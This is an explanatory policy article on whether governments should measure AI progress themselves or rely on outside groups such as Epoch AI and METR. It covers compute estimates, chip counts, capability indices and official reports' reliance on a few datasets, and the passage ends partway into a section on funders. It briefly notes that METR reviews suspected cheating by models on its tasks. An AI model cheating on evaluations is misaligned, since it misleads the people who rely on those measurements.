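# Should governments track AI progress themselves or rely on outside forecasting groups?

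## What is there to monitor, and who keeps count today?

Monitoring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means regularly measuring the resources that go into it, what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. Governments have long kept comparable figures for older industries, such as steel output or electricity generation. Many of the AI figures that officials quote come from groups outside government: nonprofits, universities and private bodies that publish trend data or forecasts. Some governments are also building in-house capacity, with their own staff, legal powers, data and methods. How to divide the work now matters in practice because laws depend on the numbers. In the European Union, developers take on extra duties once training a model has used more than a set amount of computing power, so somebody has to know which models have passed that threshold.

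An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot. Developers train it on specialised chips, using very large amounts of text, images or other data to adjust its internal values until its answers improve. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers, though each law sets its own exact definition.

### Six quantities

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and large runs use more than 10^25 of them (a one followed by 25 zeros). FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total used in training to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then correspond to the car's speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research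 institute, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Policymakers care about training compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is also easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas large training runs need thousands of physical chips and a lot of electricity, and a few firms dominate key steps in making those chips.

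But training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that developers now also improve results by letting models compute for longer while they answer and by training them on data generated by other models. There is also no agreed standard for what to include in the total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, while the EU's definition also includes later fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

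The world's stock of AI chips limits how much AI training and use can happen at one time. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by comparing the peak rate at which each chip performs a standard type of operation. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates are specifications, and real performance can differ. The count also includes chips that are ready for installation but not yet running, and it does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired.

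In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. The total is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, with entries up to late November 2026, shows the computing power of newly sold chips doubling every nine months. It also shows that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Governments need such numbers to judge whether export controls work and how much electricity to plan for. It is harder to establish who uses the chips than where they are. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because outsiders do not know how Google splits its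 chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

The cost of training runs indicates how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and so how many a regulator would have to watch. "Training cost" can mean the cost of a single run or the cost of buying the hardware. The European Commission, citing Epoch AI, gives a figure of tens of millions of euros for a single run that produces a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the second measure, defining investment as the purchase of chips, servers, switches and cables. In its median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030.

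What an AI model can do matters more to public safety than the resources used to build it. A law aimed at AI help with cyberattacks, for example, is concerned with the help a model can give. Researchers measure what models can do with structured tests called capability evaluations. Many of these are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model software tools and a task to complete.

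The best-known measure built from tests of the second sort is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each one takes. The model then attempts them, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task is

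1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but this does not mean that it could work alone for that long or do everything a person does in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from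 30 minutes to five hours.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. An update in November added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success is partly a matter of judgement. One open-ended task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

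Governments also have reason to track how developers use AI in their own research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, every other measure goes out of date sooner and officials have less time to react. Companies hold most of the evidence. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025. It thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*. Abilities relevant to AI research are also hard to test from outside. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of its November results, notes in its full title that they "are getting harder to measure".

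Finally, adoption covers the share of people and organisations that use AI and what they use it for. It matters for employment, education and productivity. Of the things to monitor, it is the closest to what official statisticians already measure, since it is usually tracked by surveying households or firms.

### Collecting data, measuring capability and forecasting

Collecting data, measuring capability and forecasting are different jobs that call for different powers and skills. Public discussion tends to treat them as a single activity, partly because the same organisation may do several of them.

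Collecting data means finding out facts that somebody already knows or could look up. A developer can work out how much compute it used, and a chipmaker knows what it shipped. The difficulty is getting access to these figures. An outsider has to piece them together from company accounts, press reports and technical papers, while a government with the right law can ask the companies directly.

Asking a developer about a model's capability may not be enough, because even the developer does not know how the model will do on a new test until someone runs it. Running a test requires engineers, suitable tasks and access to the model. To measure a model's time horizon, METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people then review suspected cases of cheating by the model. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every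 important release.

Forecasts can't be checked until later. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. A forecast like this needs a starting figure and a growth rate. Both come from data collection, so any error in the data carries over into the forecast, however good the forecaster.

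A government can do one of these jobs itself and leave the others to outside groups. The European Commission already does this to some extent. Developers must report their largest models to it directly, but it cites Epoch AI for the cost of training one. Another government might run its own tests and buy its data, or hire its own forecasters and have them rely entirely on figures that others publish.

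### The main actors

- Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps public databases on training compute, chips, data centres, costs, benchmark scores and AI use, and also publishes forecasts.
- METR tests how well models carry out long tasks, especially in software and AI research.
- The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario and publishes dated predictions about compute and capabilities.
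- Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly statistical report that draws heavily on other groups' data.
- Artificial Analysis is a company that compares models on test scores, speed and price.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart, does similar work within the Department of Commerce.
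- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.
- National statistical agencies, such as the US Census Bureau, survey businesses about their use of AI.

Of the public bodies on this list, the EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers since 2 August 2026. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

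### An example: how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", so the number of models above it roughly indicates how many the AI Office has to supervise.

Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above the threshold, plus 22 that it believes fall below but cannot confidently rule out. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware, high scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most downloaded open models, then estimated each candidate's training compute. The count runs only to about mid-2025, so the current total must be higher.

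The evidence behind the 33 is uneven. Epoch AI labels nine of its estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is high-precision because the model's size and the amount of training data are available, and a calculation from these gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI worked backwards from test scores to 1.6 × 10^25. In checks on models with known compute, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error that large could put Claude 3 Opus below 10^25. Epoch AI has no number for OpenAI's o3, but judges that the company probably trained it on this scale, given its resources.

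The EU AI Office can get better evidence because developers have to supply it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list would not be an exact count of models above the threshold, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can add models on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users.

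The other actors are less well placed to measure training compute. METR and the safety institutes examine what a model does, and the compute used to train it can't be determined from a test result alone. Scores like those from Artificial Analysis could be used to estimate compute backwards, as Epoch AI did for Claude 3 Opus, with the same margin of error. The AI Index could republish somebody else's count. A statistical agency has the skills to survey developers about training compute, but surveys of how ordinary businesses use AI don't cover this.

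Forecasts of how many such models there will be vary more widely than counts of existing ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher. xAI's Grok-3 had been the first model in Epoch's data to cross it, that February. The median scenario had about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 under less favourable assumptions about investment and the number of developers, and 528 under more favourable ones. The projections exclude models that developers never make public.

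## How do outside groups arrive at their figures?

An accurate count of models above 10^25 FLOP depends on an accurate compute estimate for each one. When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, its researchers use one of the two main methods described on its *Estimation* page. They either count the arithmetic that the training required or work out how much arithmetic the chips did in the time they ran.

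### Training compute when the developer discloses the inputs

To count the arithmetic, an analyst needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model, and the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words from which it learns:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. If the developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

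The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta disclosed enough for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

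6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also disclosed 30.84 million hours of H100 time. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. With utilisation of 35%, the hardware method gives

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The match is less impressive than it looks, because 35% is roughly the value that makes the two answers agree. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and applied the typical range of 30–50% would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations. The difference hardly matters for most policy purposes, since every value in the range is well above the EU's threshold.

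What goes into the total can matter more. Epoch AI includes the main training phase and any earlier model the developer built on, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. Because the EU counts fine-tuning, a developer could correctly report a higher figure to the European Commission than the one in Epoch AI's database.

### Training compute when the developer discloses nothing

When the maker of a 2026 model publishes neither the parameter and token counts nor the chip-hours, an analyst has to use proxies. One option is to guess the hardware inputs from press reports, the chips the company probably owns and comparable training runs. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

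The other option is to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI did for Claude 3 Opus. Its researchers collect models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. They then use the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Repeating this over many benchmarks reduces the influence of any single test, and the researchers check the result by leaving some scores out. Finally, they adjust the estimate for what they know about the developer's hardware.

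This works only if the reference models turn compute into performance about as efficiently as the model in question. For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI restricted the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Newer training methods make such comparisons harder. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first phase of training, although o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success, so an analyst who attributed the higher score to a larger first phase would have been badly wrong.

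Using estimates of this kind to study how compute affects benchmark scores would also be partly circular, because the estimates come from a curve that relates the two. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry. The ranges below are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
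|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the inputs, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | An important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 either way | The analyst has only plausible ranges for the main inputs |

The last range is very wide. With a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 10^24 to just under 10^27, so a regulator could not tell whether the model was under the EU's threshold or far above it.

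Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in a summary that links to data from July 2026. Training compute has been growing fast, so there have quite possibly been larger runs with too little public evidence for an estimate.

### Cost, chips and data centres

Analysts use the same inputs to estimate the cost of a training run. They price each chip-hour using either what a cloud company would charge or a share of what the hardware cost to buy. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $62 million.

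The purchase method spreads the capital cost of hardware over its working life. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic, has a capital cost of $35 billion and about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Over four years of constant use, this is about $1.43 an hour, which would make the same training run cost $44 million. Neither result includes staff, failed runs or earlier experiments. A published training cost therefore means little unless the publisher explains what it covers.

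Electricity is a smaller part of the cost. To estimate the power a training run draws, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, then by another factor, which has fallen to 1.08, for cooling and other losses. The result is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, which adds up to about 43 gigawatt-hours over Llama's training. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $3.4 million.

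Epoch AI keeps one dataset of chip shipments and revenue by vendor and another of the materials used to make the chips. Listed companies have to publish their revenue, and dividing it by an average price gives an estimate of the number of chips. If the assumed price is 20% too low, the estimate will be 25% too high. The materials data provide a partial check, because each advanced chip needs a certain amount of silicon wafer, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and vendors can't have shipped more chips than these supplies allow. Separate datasets divide the chips among owners and users, with 90% intervals around the estimates for users.

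Data centres are easier to observe because they are large and take a long time to build. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) describes using satellite images and permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction schedule of the largest sites. Images taken over several months show how construction is progressing, and permits can contain details of planned buildings and equipment. A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run.

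The New Carlisle site shows how much depends on the last step. Its power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts would be enough for nearly 800,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, while Epoch AI's figure is equivalent to 700,000. A different type of chip could explain the gap, but a photograph of the roof doesn't show which chips are inside. Coverage is also uneven. In January 2026, Epoch AI listed extending its satellite tracking to China and other countries among the projects that would need larger donations.

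### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models answer almost every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index) on one scale. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners can compare pupils who sat different exams as long as enough others sat both.

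Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula at its core:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI separates models better around this level but is of little use far above it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By the formula, models at those levels should score 98.7% and 98.0% on ARC-AGI, a difference that random variation could hide, so Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to rank them.

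Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores, since none of these is known in advance. On 4 November 2026 it published a new Bayesian method for this. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, a profile of the statistician who leads the work, gives the reasons for the new method as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

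A Bayesian analysis starts from a wide range of possible values for every unknown. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that would make the observed scores likely. The result is a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI publishes the average and an interval that excludes the lowest and highest 5%. The method allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and it does not use release dates, training compute or the developer's identity.

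Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no stated uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, crossing the 20-point gap between the two anchors would take about 17 months. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so a very strong new model could be left out because it does too well on the existing benchmarks.

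The intervals reflect noise in the scores but don't account for doubts about whether the benchmarks test the right things. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub also mixes its own measurements with scores from developers and other parties. A single number can hide differences that matter to a regulator. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 points, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

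### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, but it depends on knowing how long tasks take people. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR assembled 170 tasks in research and software engineering, including a set of very short ones. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted an attempt as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow person.

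METR then fits the curve from the previous section separately for each model and uses it to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Plotting these time horizons against release dates shows that they doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

The choice of a 50% success rate makes a large difference. If the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), with b = 1, a model whose 50% horizon h is four hours would have an 80% horizon of only one hour. An official who wants to know which jobs a model can do reliably should look at the 80% horizon.

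METR's time horizon trend is more solid than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the times people took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out one bias that might also affect the trend. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

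A bigger problem arises when models can complete nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including plenty that the model fails. Without those failures, the curve can shift a long way to the right and still fit the data.

METR has responded by adding tasks. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, using a new set of tasks, and the new values were mostly within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). It left out the other models for several reasons, including that some were no longer publicly available. An outside group can therefore lose the ability to repeat an old measurement when a company retires a model.

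In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally because there were few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. The interval was too wide for a government to tell whether AI could do a day's work or more than a week's.

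The much longer tasks that METR added in November extend the range, but timing people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, and open-ended work often has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America reported that models still did worse than people at one such task, scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have found reinforcement learning easiest to apply where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so a time horizon based mainly on such tasks may overstate what models can do elsewhere.

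### What METR made of OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because no model has yet reached the lowest possible loss and measuring it doesn't require timing people. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss measures how far off its predictions are on text that the developer kept out of the training data, so a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens.

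Outsiders normally can't calculate a closed model's loss. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers by this measure and using it in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

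Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that OpenAI's models typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

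The break in the trend is large, but its cause is uncertain. The second line covers only about nine months and a handful of models. The earlier rate was also so low that almost any return to progress would produce a high ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

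In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong forum commenter gw offers an ordinary explanation for the steep line, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line shows one company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it into the future or apply it to the whole industry. gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out of its report.

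The loss could also mislead for technical reasons. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. OpenAI also says that the set of test code is small. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not include. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

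The loss departs from its trend, but the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports.

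METR couldn't do this work until OpenAI decided to publish. The company chose the test data, the models and the release date while proposing the measure as a basis for industry limits. An outside group can therefore redo METR's line-fitting but can't check the losses, though this doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's step and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. He also discussed the drawbacks of basing limits on loss, which does not reflect reinforcement learning. A second company's data helps, but losses from different companies are directly comparable only if they are measured on the same test text and adjusted for differences in how the models divide it into tokens.

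Closer access does not necessarily lead to more public evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal information but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

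## How much do official claims depend on a few private datasets?

Officials often leave out the uncertainty range when they quote an outside group's estimate. They may also leave out who made the estimate, because a figure can pass through two or three publications before it reaches a government document. One common intermediate source is the AI Index, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

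### Counts of notable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits Epoch AI for its charts of the number of models, training compute, the world's stock of AI chips and data centre power. The report counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Epoch AI decides which models are notable, using criteria such as technical advances, historical significance and citations. Stanford HAI warns that this hand-picked list is not a census.

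South Korea's science ministry publicised the country's third place on the day the report came out, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days later, the ministry announced that the count of Korean models was wrong. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the ministry had asked for further checks and that Stanford HAI was going to raise the number from five to eight. The eight include all five models from the government's development programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

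The original list had left out more than a third of the country's notable models, and the ministry had repeated the error. The correction came quickly because the ministry had a stake in the result. Countries whose officials don't check may stay undercounted, and governments have little reason to report models wrongly included on their country's list.

Counts for past years also change as Epoch AI adds models to its database. The chart for 2024 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) adds up to 61 notable models, but a chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Comparing the new figure for 2025 with the old one for 2024 gives growth of 56%. The 2026 edition's own figures show a 3% fall, which Stanford HAI presents as a finding. That fall could disappear if Epoch AI adds as many late entries for 2025 as it did for 2024.

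### The US share of AI compute

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* that the United States had about 74% of the world's compute capacity for AI. Three months earlier, Haag (2025), a Federal Reserve economist, had published the same percentage in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, along with 14% for China and 4.8% for the EU.

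Both documents took the number from Epoch AI's dataset of large chip clusters, which covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Both mention this in a note to a chart, but the main text of each presents 74% as a share of the world's capacity. It is really the US share of the clusters that Epoch AI had found. The share of the whole depends on the clusters it had not found:

US share of world compute = c × 74% + (1 − c) × s

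If the dataset covers 15% of world compute and the United States has 60% of the rest, the United States has 62% of the total. Without any assumption about the US share of the rest, the dataset is compatible with a US share of the total anywhere from under 15% to about 95%.

The 74% figure is probably close to correct. Epoch AI's later estimate, which is based on chip sales and covers much more of the market, puts the US share at 72%. The different method makes this a useful check, but Epoch AI produced both estimates.

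The cluster dataset has other users. Stanford HAI uses it to count state-backed AI supercomputers in each region and treats the count as a rough indicator of national control over AI infrastructure. A policy specialist at the KIRA Center told Epoch AI that the center's report on Germany's compute strategy relied heavily on the dataset and informed conversations with senior policymakers. An official could therefore cite the White House, the Federal Reserve, Stanford and a German think tank while relying on only one source of data.

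The Top500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, an older alternative, has become less useful. China stopped reporting its machines in 2023, so other countries' shares may now look too large, as Haag notes. Data on model size has also become less useful. The parameter counts in the AI Index have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes at least partly to frontier developers no longer publishing them.

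Outside groups can also change what they cover. For 2026, Epoch AI planned to concentrate on the most advanced models and follow other development less closely. That makes sense for an organisation with 21 full-time staff, but it could make its model counts less reliable for countries whose models are mostly behind the frontier.

### What the White House report is built on

The Council of Economic Advisers' report has 14 charts. The table groups them by the main source that the council credits.

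| Main source | Charts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 | Training compute, training cost, AI company revenue (three charts), models by country, compute by country, hardware used for Chinese models |
| Quid, a commercial data provider | 2 | Private investment |
| METR | 1 | Length of tasks that AI can complete |
| US Census Bureau | 1 | Firms' use of AI |
| Pew and academic surveys | 1 | Workers' use of generative AI |
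| Air Street Capital, an investment firm | 1 | Announced government spending |

Only the Census Bureau's chart comes from a government survey. The council also cites METR's March 2025 study for the view that AI agents cannot yet carry out substantial projects on their own. The study was ten months old when the council cited it. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, as METR estimated, it would have grown about 2.7-fold by then.

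The Council of Economic Advisers and Stanford HAI both rely on Epoch AI's data for their estimates of growth in training compute. The Council gives about fourfold a year since 2010, while Stanford HAI gives a doubling every five months, or 5.3-fold a year. Because the estimates share a source, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ mainly because they cover different models and periods.

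### Commercial data

Readers can trace Epoch AI's estimates to individual models, but investment figures are harder to trace. The council says US private AI investment totaled more than $470 billion from 2013 to 2024. It cites Haag, who cites the AI Index, which gets its investment data from Quid. Quid sells its data, so a reader without a subscription can't see which companies and deals are in the total.

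The council also gives two different numbers for US private investment in 2024, $94 billion and $109 billion, and credits Quid for both charts. Inflation probably explains the gap, which matches the rise in US consumer prices between 2021 and 2024, but the council labels both numbers only as US dollars.

International organisations also use private data. Haag reports that AI skills are 2.6 times as common in the United States as they are on average worldwide, and credits the figure to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD calculates it from the skills that LinkedIn members list on their profiles.

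Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) used a McKinsey projection to warn that the country could be 5 gigawatts short of the computing capacity it needs by 2030. DSIT says the projection is not a final government view. The same document counts 165 new large models in 2024, up from 30 in 2022. This count probably comes from Epoch AI, because its cut-off of 100,000 exaFLOP equals 10^23 FLOP, the threshold in the Epoch AI data that the Council of Economic Advisers used to count models by country.

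DSIT then used McKinsey's demand projections in its own model of AI's environmental effects, so an error in the projections would carry over into the official emissions figures. DSIT replaced its original emissions estimate in April 2026, and its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) now gives 34 to 123 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent over ten years.

The revised text also shows that a government can make basic mistakes when it does its own modelling. It says that AI computing in Britain could consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year by 2035, which can't be right because the upper figure is more than all the rain that falls on the United Kingdom in a year. DSIT probably meant litres, which would make the published numbers a thousand times too high.

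### Advice from the same people

The European Commission depends on Epoch AI for expertise as well as data. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the Commission's study on compute thresholds with Erben and two others. The study is part of a series by 15 outside experts that informed the Commission's guidelines for developers, according to the JRC (2025), the Commission's science service.

The authors write that much of their guidance draws on limited data and informal discussions with employees of AI companies. So the Commission got some of its information about developers indirectly from the developers' own staff.

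The study recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, while Epoch AI says that it does not make policy recommendations. These positions are formally compatible, since the study states that it does not speak for its authors' employers. But Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold and the study's advice on where to set it do not give an official two independent opinions.

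### Who pays Epoch AI and METR?

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor.

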